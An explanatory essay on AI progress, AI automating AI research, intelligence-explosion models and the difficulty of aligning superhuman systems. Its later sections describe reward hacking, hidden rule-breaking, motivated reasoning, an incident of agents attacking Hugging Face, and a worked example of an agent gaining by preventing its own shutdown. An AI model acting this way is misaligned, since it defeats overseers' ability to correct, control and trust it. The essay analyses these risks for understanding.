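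Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same result from less computing. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which is a factor of about 6.3 a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ a year from now. A lab could therefore train much better models each year without increasing its computing budget.

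Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, while OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gave a figure of 40-fold. The research that Chan and colleagues cite found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the ability, with some of the fall coming from better hardware.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If so, outsiders who rely on those estimates have probably understated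 how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips.

Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the recent acceleration. It works best where a computer can score the result, which fits the pattern Epoch AI found. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons had been growing tenfold a year but expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A lab can increase a small budget tenfold several times, but it can't keep doing so once the budget is large. Data may also become a constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too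 slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. However, AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which pushes toward faster progress.

### Benchmarks and real work

A model can pass a test without doing the job well. SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's automated tests on its solution. In March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, examined solutions that passed. Project maintainers rejected about half of them, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, citing code quality and departures from the project's conventions. Automated tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also have to consider whether people will be able to read it later.

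Later models have not closed this gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update found a similar shortfall on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

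Ramez Naam makes the sharpest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the best model of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on METR's tasks and on the companies' internal work.

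Some of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible as stated, no model could reach 80%. OpenAI's results look much better at a lower standard. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents, working unaided, had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. So the 50% horizon on real work at OpenAI is probably a couple of hours, which is far below what the METR trend suggests but is improving fast.

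METR had given reasons to expect such a gap. Its human testers start each task without background, as a new hire would, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work. Horizons also vary by subject. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

Reliability is a further limit, since many jobs need a success rate above 80%. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% success gives a time horizon of about half a minute. That extrapolation is risky, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. But it helps explain why a model that can sometimes do two hours of work still needs someone to check it.

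The gap is a good reason for a director to doubt that AI will soon run a business unit on its own, but it is less reassuring about dangerous uses. Messy code is hard to maintain, but it can still work in an attack on a computer system, and an attacker can often try again after a failure.

### When do people expect it?

The largest survey of AI researchers predates most of the progress described above. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answer gave even odds by 2047. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so respondents evidently had no settled view.

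In November 2026, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. This finding prompted the shortest current forecasts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a similar timeline for full recursive self-improvement, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Outsiders can't fully check METR's finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

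In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave a median forecast of three years to AGI. Naam thinks forecasts like these need revising in light of the internal data, and that the gap between them and real work is growing. The modelling is consistent with nearly any view. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one poorly known number, the rate at which each successive doubling gets easier or harder, can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

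More facts about today's systems may not settle the argument about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said on the subject. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, describe current technology in much the same way but differ on how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from mistakes.

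Forecasters have a mixed record. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. More recent forecasters have often been too cautious. Researchers' median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but six months later its own model disproved the Erdős conjecture. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

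Others expected progress sooner than it came. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two that month. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that August, and a commenter on tdo's LessWrong page noted that they were at 75%. These misses soon stopped looking like evidence of a slowdown. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after August 2025, and by November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

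## Could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

The forecasts with the earliest dates for superintelligence rest on Good's point that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. In a passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

Whether AI that builds better AI sets off an explosion depends on how much each generation adds and how long it takes to arrive. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 50% better, which builds one that is 25% better, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its maker, but none ever reaches two and a half times the ability of the first.

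Chan and colleagues update the argument by treating AI systems as a workforce. AI systems that can do AI research add to the number of researchers. The larger workforce finds ways to make the next systems more capable or able to run on less computing power, so the same chips then support an even larger or better workforce. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements because a lab can use a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

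The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading labs employ. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its chips for research and none for customers.

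Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than intelligence explosion. Ord uses it for any process in which AI helps build better AI, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon taper off. In that sense it started years ago, so a director who hears that it has begun should ask how much of the work AI is doing.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents that other agents start. The figure measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends six hours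 on a hopeless approach still adds six hours to the total.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than from greater ability. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

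The agents still need people, particularly on longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. But agents were good at fixing broken experiments, so several teams that held office hours to help researchers with them had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped holding them.

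OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The difference between the two is probably larger than it sounds, because someone still has to define the intern's tasks, and OpenAI's staff still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

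Anthropic's figures rose even faster. AI's share of the code that the company approved went from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, described this as work that Claude "leads." That share can't keep growing at the same rate, because two more doublings would take it past 100%. The remaining work is also likely to be harder to hand over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model development into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI has mostly taken over writing code.

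### Has it made progress faster?

A lab could automate a great deal of work without improving its models any faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether progress has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

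Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

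The size of the speed-up is hard to reconcile with other evidence, because progress doesn't speed up as much as researchers do. Their experiments also need chips, which don't arrive any sooner. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its guess is that research labour would have to become about five times as fast. By that guess, if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's progress by speeding up its staff, they would be working almost five times as fast as before.

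OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents much less than that. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. People may be bad at answering such questions, and the two companies may differ. But a board told that AI has doubled progress should know that the people using it might give a lower estimate.

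In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### A model of the feedback loop

To work out whether full automation would lead to an explosion, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for technological progress:

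dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the lab's software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power. E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which A improves. λ (lambda) describes how much extra research labour helps, with each doubling of E multiplying dA/dt by 2^λ. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E stayed constant, each doubling of A would divide A's percentage growth rate by 2^β, so with β = 1 the growth rate would halve.

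When people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on the software. If a lab makes its models twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

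growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, fully automated research speeds up over time. If r is exactly 1, it continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

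In their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Since λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time training efficiency takes to double today.

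For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Now suppose λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, so that r = 0.8. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so the next one takes about 15% longer. The table compares both cases to steady growth.

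| Doubling of A | r ≈ 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | r = 1 | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.8, β = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better in every column, so whether that takes 17 months or more than six years depends entirely on how a few parameters balance.

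A dangerous burst of progress is still possible if r is below 1. The example starts from today's pace, as though AI researchers merely replaced the human ones. If automation also made the workforce ten times larger overnight, with λ = 0.8 research would go 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast. The first doubling would take about three weeks, and all nine about a year. Progress would slow throughout, but from a very high starting speed. This calculation, like the others, assumes the new researchers never have to wait for chips.

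### How much do we know about r?

The evidence for r above 1 is thin. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% credible intervals (the ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value) are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, so the debate still needs experiments.

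λ = 1.40 is also a strange number. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be at most 1, because larger groups duplicate each other's work and have more trouble coordinating. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 1 and β still at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and there would be no explosion.

That is probably too harsh, because the odd value of λ affects the timing more than the conclusion. When the number of researchers and the quality of their results both grow steadily, the data pin down r, the ratio of λ to β, much better than either number separately. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

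The most serious problem is that the historical data come from years when labs were also using far more computing power every year. Chan and colleagues point out that some software ideas only work well at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. An analysis that credits such gains to researchers' ideas will overestimate r for a period when the number of chips is roughly fixed, which is the situation the model is supposed to describe.

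Several other errors have the opposite effect and make an intelligence explosion seem less likely. Most estimates count only improvements in pre-training and miss those in post-training and in the software around the AI model. The equation also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. But no number of mediocre mathematicians may be able to replace one brilliant one, so a more capable AI could contribute more than the equation allows.

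Some errors could make estimates of r either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who have published papers in a field, so their estimate depends on where they draw the field's boundaries. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently labs train models, while the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends more directly on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether the two have similar values of r. Economists have tested equations like this one on economies and technologies that grow by a few per cent a year, not on anything that doubles every few weeks.

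### What could hold the process back?

β already covers the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. The model leaves out four other obstacles.

**Computing power for experiments.** An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. If there aren't enough, millions of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how much this matters in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two economic models and got opposite answers. In one, labour and computing power are substitutes, so a lab with more researchers can make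 do with fewer chips. In the other, which takes account of the growing size of the leading AI models, they are complements, so extra researchers are little use without more chips.

The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. If they do, Chan and colleagues conclude, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't fix this, because although they make each experiment cheaper, they also let the lab train a more powerful model for the same money, and a realistic test then has to be larger too. If small experiments are good enough, limited computing power is much less of an obstacle. Researchers can already predict some features of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the question, because its researchers ran a record number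 of experiments each in August 2026 but the company also had far more chips than the year before.

A lack of training data could limit an intelligence explosion. New internet text is in short supply, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and programming, and it also suits AI research, since an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. It is harder to apply to biology, which often requires slow experiments on living cells. An explosion might therefore produce a system far better than people at writing software and designing AI, but much less capable at developing drugs.

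Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes a person ten days, and AI can do nine days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes a day, so research goes at most ten times as fast. If AI can do only half the work, research goes at most twice as fast. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The uneven success rates of OpenAI's agents suggest that some of these bottlenecks already exist.

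A fixed limit of this kind would prevent an explosion, but the limit may move as AI learns to do more of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Tom Davidson and three economists found that explosive growth is possible in principle if labs automate new tasks fast enough. The result assumes that AI is improving hardware as well as software, and there is little data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

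**Slow training runs.** A leading model can take three months or more to train. In the worked example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about 16 days, so most of the doublings would be over before one such run finished. Labs can avoid some delay by improving an existing model through post-training, or by using efficiency gains to reach a given ability level with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help.

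### Why the length of each cycle matters

If every doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as in the worked example, even infinitely many doublings take a total of only 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. In the model, A therefore becomes infinite on a particular date, less than two months after progress has become ten times faster. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual defence is that an equation can fit well for a while and then fail, as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas a lab improves its systems in steps. It trains a model, puts it to work, and some time later has a better one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

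If every cycle takes at least a week, only finitely many cycles can happen before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the individual improvements are. A can grow toward infinity in finite time only if the cycle lengths shrink toward zero quickly enough for their total to be finite. Cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many would fit into that time. Cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit.

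If the cycles do shrink quickly enough, adding the same small amount to A each time would suffice, because there would be infinitely many additions. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after takes six months. If this continues, computer speed reaches infinity after four years.

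Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can complete an improvement cycle in seconds by rewriting its own scaffolding, but it soon runs out of improvements to make if the underlying model stays the same. A better way to pre-train models takes months to yield benefits, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

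If Chan and colleagues' example had a minimum cycle, so that improved systems could join the research workforce only once every three months, and everything else stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 27 months rather than 17, and A would never become infinite. Growth would still accelerate, because each three-month step would bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

Ord thinks progress is likely to start at the pace that human research allows, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycles. Once the cycles can't get shorter, progress would settle at a much higher but steady percentage rate. It would finally level off as the systems approach some limit, perhaps of the chips, the training data or neural networks as a method. The last of these limits might still leave the systems far better than people.

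The two papers use the letter r for different quantities. In Chan and colleagues' work it is the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. Each is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values can differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. In the worked example, β is almost exactly 1, so both are about 1.39 and the difference is easy to miss.

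Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. For example, if growth were 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, progress would keep accelerating but never reach a singularity, even though the early figures look like the start of one. Near the borderline, very small differences decide the outcome, and measurements of AI ability are much too rough to detect them. Ord suggests that leading labs might have to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

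None of this makes rapid progress safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, the world would get a decade of progress every year. People would have a tenth of the time to notice a problem in one generation of systems before the next arrived.

### What AI researchers expect

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The participants worked at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

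The researchers largely agreed about the next stage, in which AI agents get better at programming and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading labs. People at the labs see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know something that the academics don't. But they also work for companies whose value depends partly on rapid progress, and people who expect an explosion may be more likely to join a lab.

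Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the systems that are best at AI research increasingly to themselves. If they are right, the public may not see the most important evidence about an explosion until well after it has started. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these views are across the field, and the interviews took place before most of the automation that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026.

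Sceptics rightly point out that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Technology has fed back into its own development before. Better computer chips, for example, ran better software for designing chips, and the result was decades of fast but fairly steady progress that needed more and more researchers. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues accepted that automated research had not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they thought the newest systems were probably getting close.

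However, the historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because people did most of the work in all of those earlier cases, and their number could not double whenever the technology improved. The theory is about what happens once AI does most of the research and its numbers can grow that way, and no lab has reached that point yet. A company that waits to see an explosion before preparing for it may have only a few months to prepare.

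## Why would a system smarter than its makers be hard to make safe?

A short preparation time would matter less if highly capable systems were easy to make safe. The usual argument that they would not be has five premises:

1. Training rewards what people can score, which is not quite what they want.
2. A system that behaves well in training may behave badly in new situations.
3. People cannot reliably judge work that they do not understand.
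4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources.
5. Once a system is superintelligent, people may be unable to correct a serious mistake.

None of this requires the system to dislike people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for two decades and accepts all five premises, draws the bleakest conclusion. *The Problem* (2025) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon. Critics of that figure tend to accept some of the premises and dispute others.

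### When a score comes apart from its purpose

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the program for scoring points, expecting it to race. Instead it learned to circle one area endlessly, hitting the same targets without finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) attributes such behaviour to a "misspecified reward function," a scoring rule that fails to capture what its designers want.

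Suppose a company trains an AI agent to handle customer complaints and gives it one point for each complaint it marks as resolved. If the agent works carefully, it marks 6 complaints an hour as resolved and actually solves 90% of them. If it rushes, it marks 30 and solves 10%. Rushing helps fewer customers but earns five times as many points, so training will make it more common.

The company could add a reviewer who checks one closed complaint in ten and deducts ten points for each one the agent did not solve. The average deduction for a false closure is then one point, which cancels the point it earned, so on average the score equals the number of complaints solved. But this works only if the reviewer can recognise a false closure.

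| Per hour | Careful work | Rushed work |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 6 | 30 |
| Complaints solved | 5.4 | 3 |
| Score without a reviewer | 6 | 30 |
| Score if the reviewer recognises every false closure checked | 5.4 | 3 |
| Score if the reviewer recognises half of them | 5.7 | 16.5 |

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour breaking a safety rule whenever doing so still increases reward after subtracting the expected penalties.

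The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a system with this sort of flaw would ever get an important job. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less, so over-literal systems fail early. They also expect agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

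The company would probably learn of crude failures quickly, because angry customers would complain within days. But early tests remove only the faults that somebody notices, and the company would respond to those faults with a new score, which again rewards whatever the reviewer can see.

Most modern language models could explain what customers wanted, so misunderstanding is rarely why they fail. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because a model can pass an ethics test without having the values that the test is about.

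### Good behaviour in new situations

MIRI's main analogy for inner alignment is human evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, but it did not produce people who care about that above all. It produced, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise give an AI system a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

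The analogy with evolution shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it will. As MIRI concedes, deep learning is much less random than natural selection. A lab can also notice a bad result and train against it, which evolution could not do.

Pachocki nevertheless calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. Here he is more concerned with value alignment than goal alignment. Suppose a manufacturer tells an agent to cut the cost of its parts by 10%. Goal alignment gets the agent to look for cheaper suppliers. If the cheapest one uses forced labour, and nobody told the agent to avoid that, the company is relying on value alignment. He admits the boundary is blurry, since properly pursuing a goal includes working out what the person intended.

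Value alignment gets harder to check as systems improve. They work with more abstract ideas, deal with other AI systems, and face situations less and less like those in training. They also have to hold the same values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train for alignment. One adds alignment to reinforcement learning by having an evaluator, usually another AI, compare the model's actions with a written set of principles and reward those that fit. This method is brittle because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalizes to others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face respected a boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

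The other approach draws on pre-training. Human writing depicts many honest and considerate people, and a network that can predict their words has some grasp of how such people behave. Developers can add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model toward imitating the well-behaved part of what it has read. But later training can undo the effect. If a lab rewards the model heavily for achieving very hard objectives, the model can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound principled but justify whatever achieves the objective.

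OpenAI combines the two methods, one of which is weak in situations that training does not cover and the other where training pressure is strongest. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he says the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, a lab has to rely on testing.

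Some sceptics find the record of testing reassuring. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that standard techniques have cut catastrophic failure rates by orders of magnitude year after year. It also treats sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users, as evidence of too much deference rather than a drive for power. However, we would also expect sycophancy if people give higher ratings to answers they like, and MIRI lists flattery among the predictable faults of training on human ratings. El Louadi was writing in November 2025, about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face.

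A more careful objection is that AI systems could have strange motives and still be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the fear that training will leave AI systems with a mix of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe once the systems are more powerful. But a bookkeeper who is honest only because he loves tidy columns is still honest. Similarly, an AI system's motives have to produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets, which is a lower standard than sharing human values in every respect.

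MIRI argues that the most important of those situations, a real opportunity to take control, can't be reproduced in a test. It compares testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. This is a strong point about any system that can tell a test from reality. It shows that the system's earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence that it wouldn't misuse the opportunity, but not that it would misuse it.

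### Judging work that nobody understands

The reviewer in the complaints example could at least find out whether a customer's problem had gone away. If the agent instead designs a new drug, or a plan for running a national power grid, that is too advanced for any human expert to check, reviewers can only score how convincing it looks. MIRI thinks training on human ratings fails completely at this point. OpenAI said something similar in a 2023 announcement, quoted by MIRI, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us."

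The natural objection is that checking work is often much easier than doing it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, however hard it was to solve, and a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof that no person could have found. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions several ways people can get help: language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, simpler and more reliable systems that oversee more capable ones, and systems that pass a decision to a person when they are unsure. It adds that people checking a system for deception have an advantage because they can examine its internals.

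Whether people can check the work of a system smarter than they are depends on the kind of work. They mostly can when there is a definite right answer, as in mathematics. A ten-year business strategy is much harder to check, because it has no list of steps that a computer could verify and its results arrive too late to be a useful test. AI reviewers can help with such work, but only if they are trustworthy, and labs train them with much the same methods as the systems they review.

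### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility. MIRI uses this example to make a point about goals in general. Money, computing power and influence are useful for nearly any goal, so a capable system pursuing an unintended one will probably come into conflict with people over them. It also has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has nothing like a survival instinct.

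Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task if it keeps running, but there is a 5% chance that its operators will shut it down before it starts. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. If it could prevent the shutdown, this would rise to 80%. The gain of four percentage points is the same whether the task is to cure a disease or to sell furniture.

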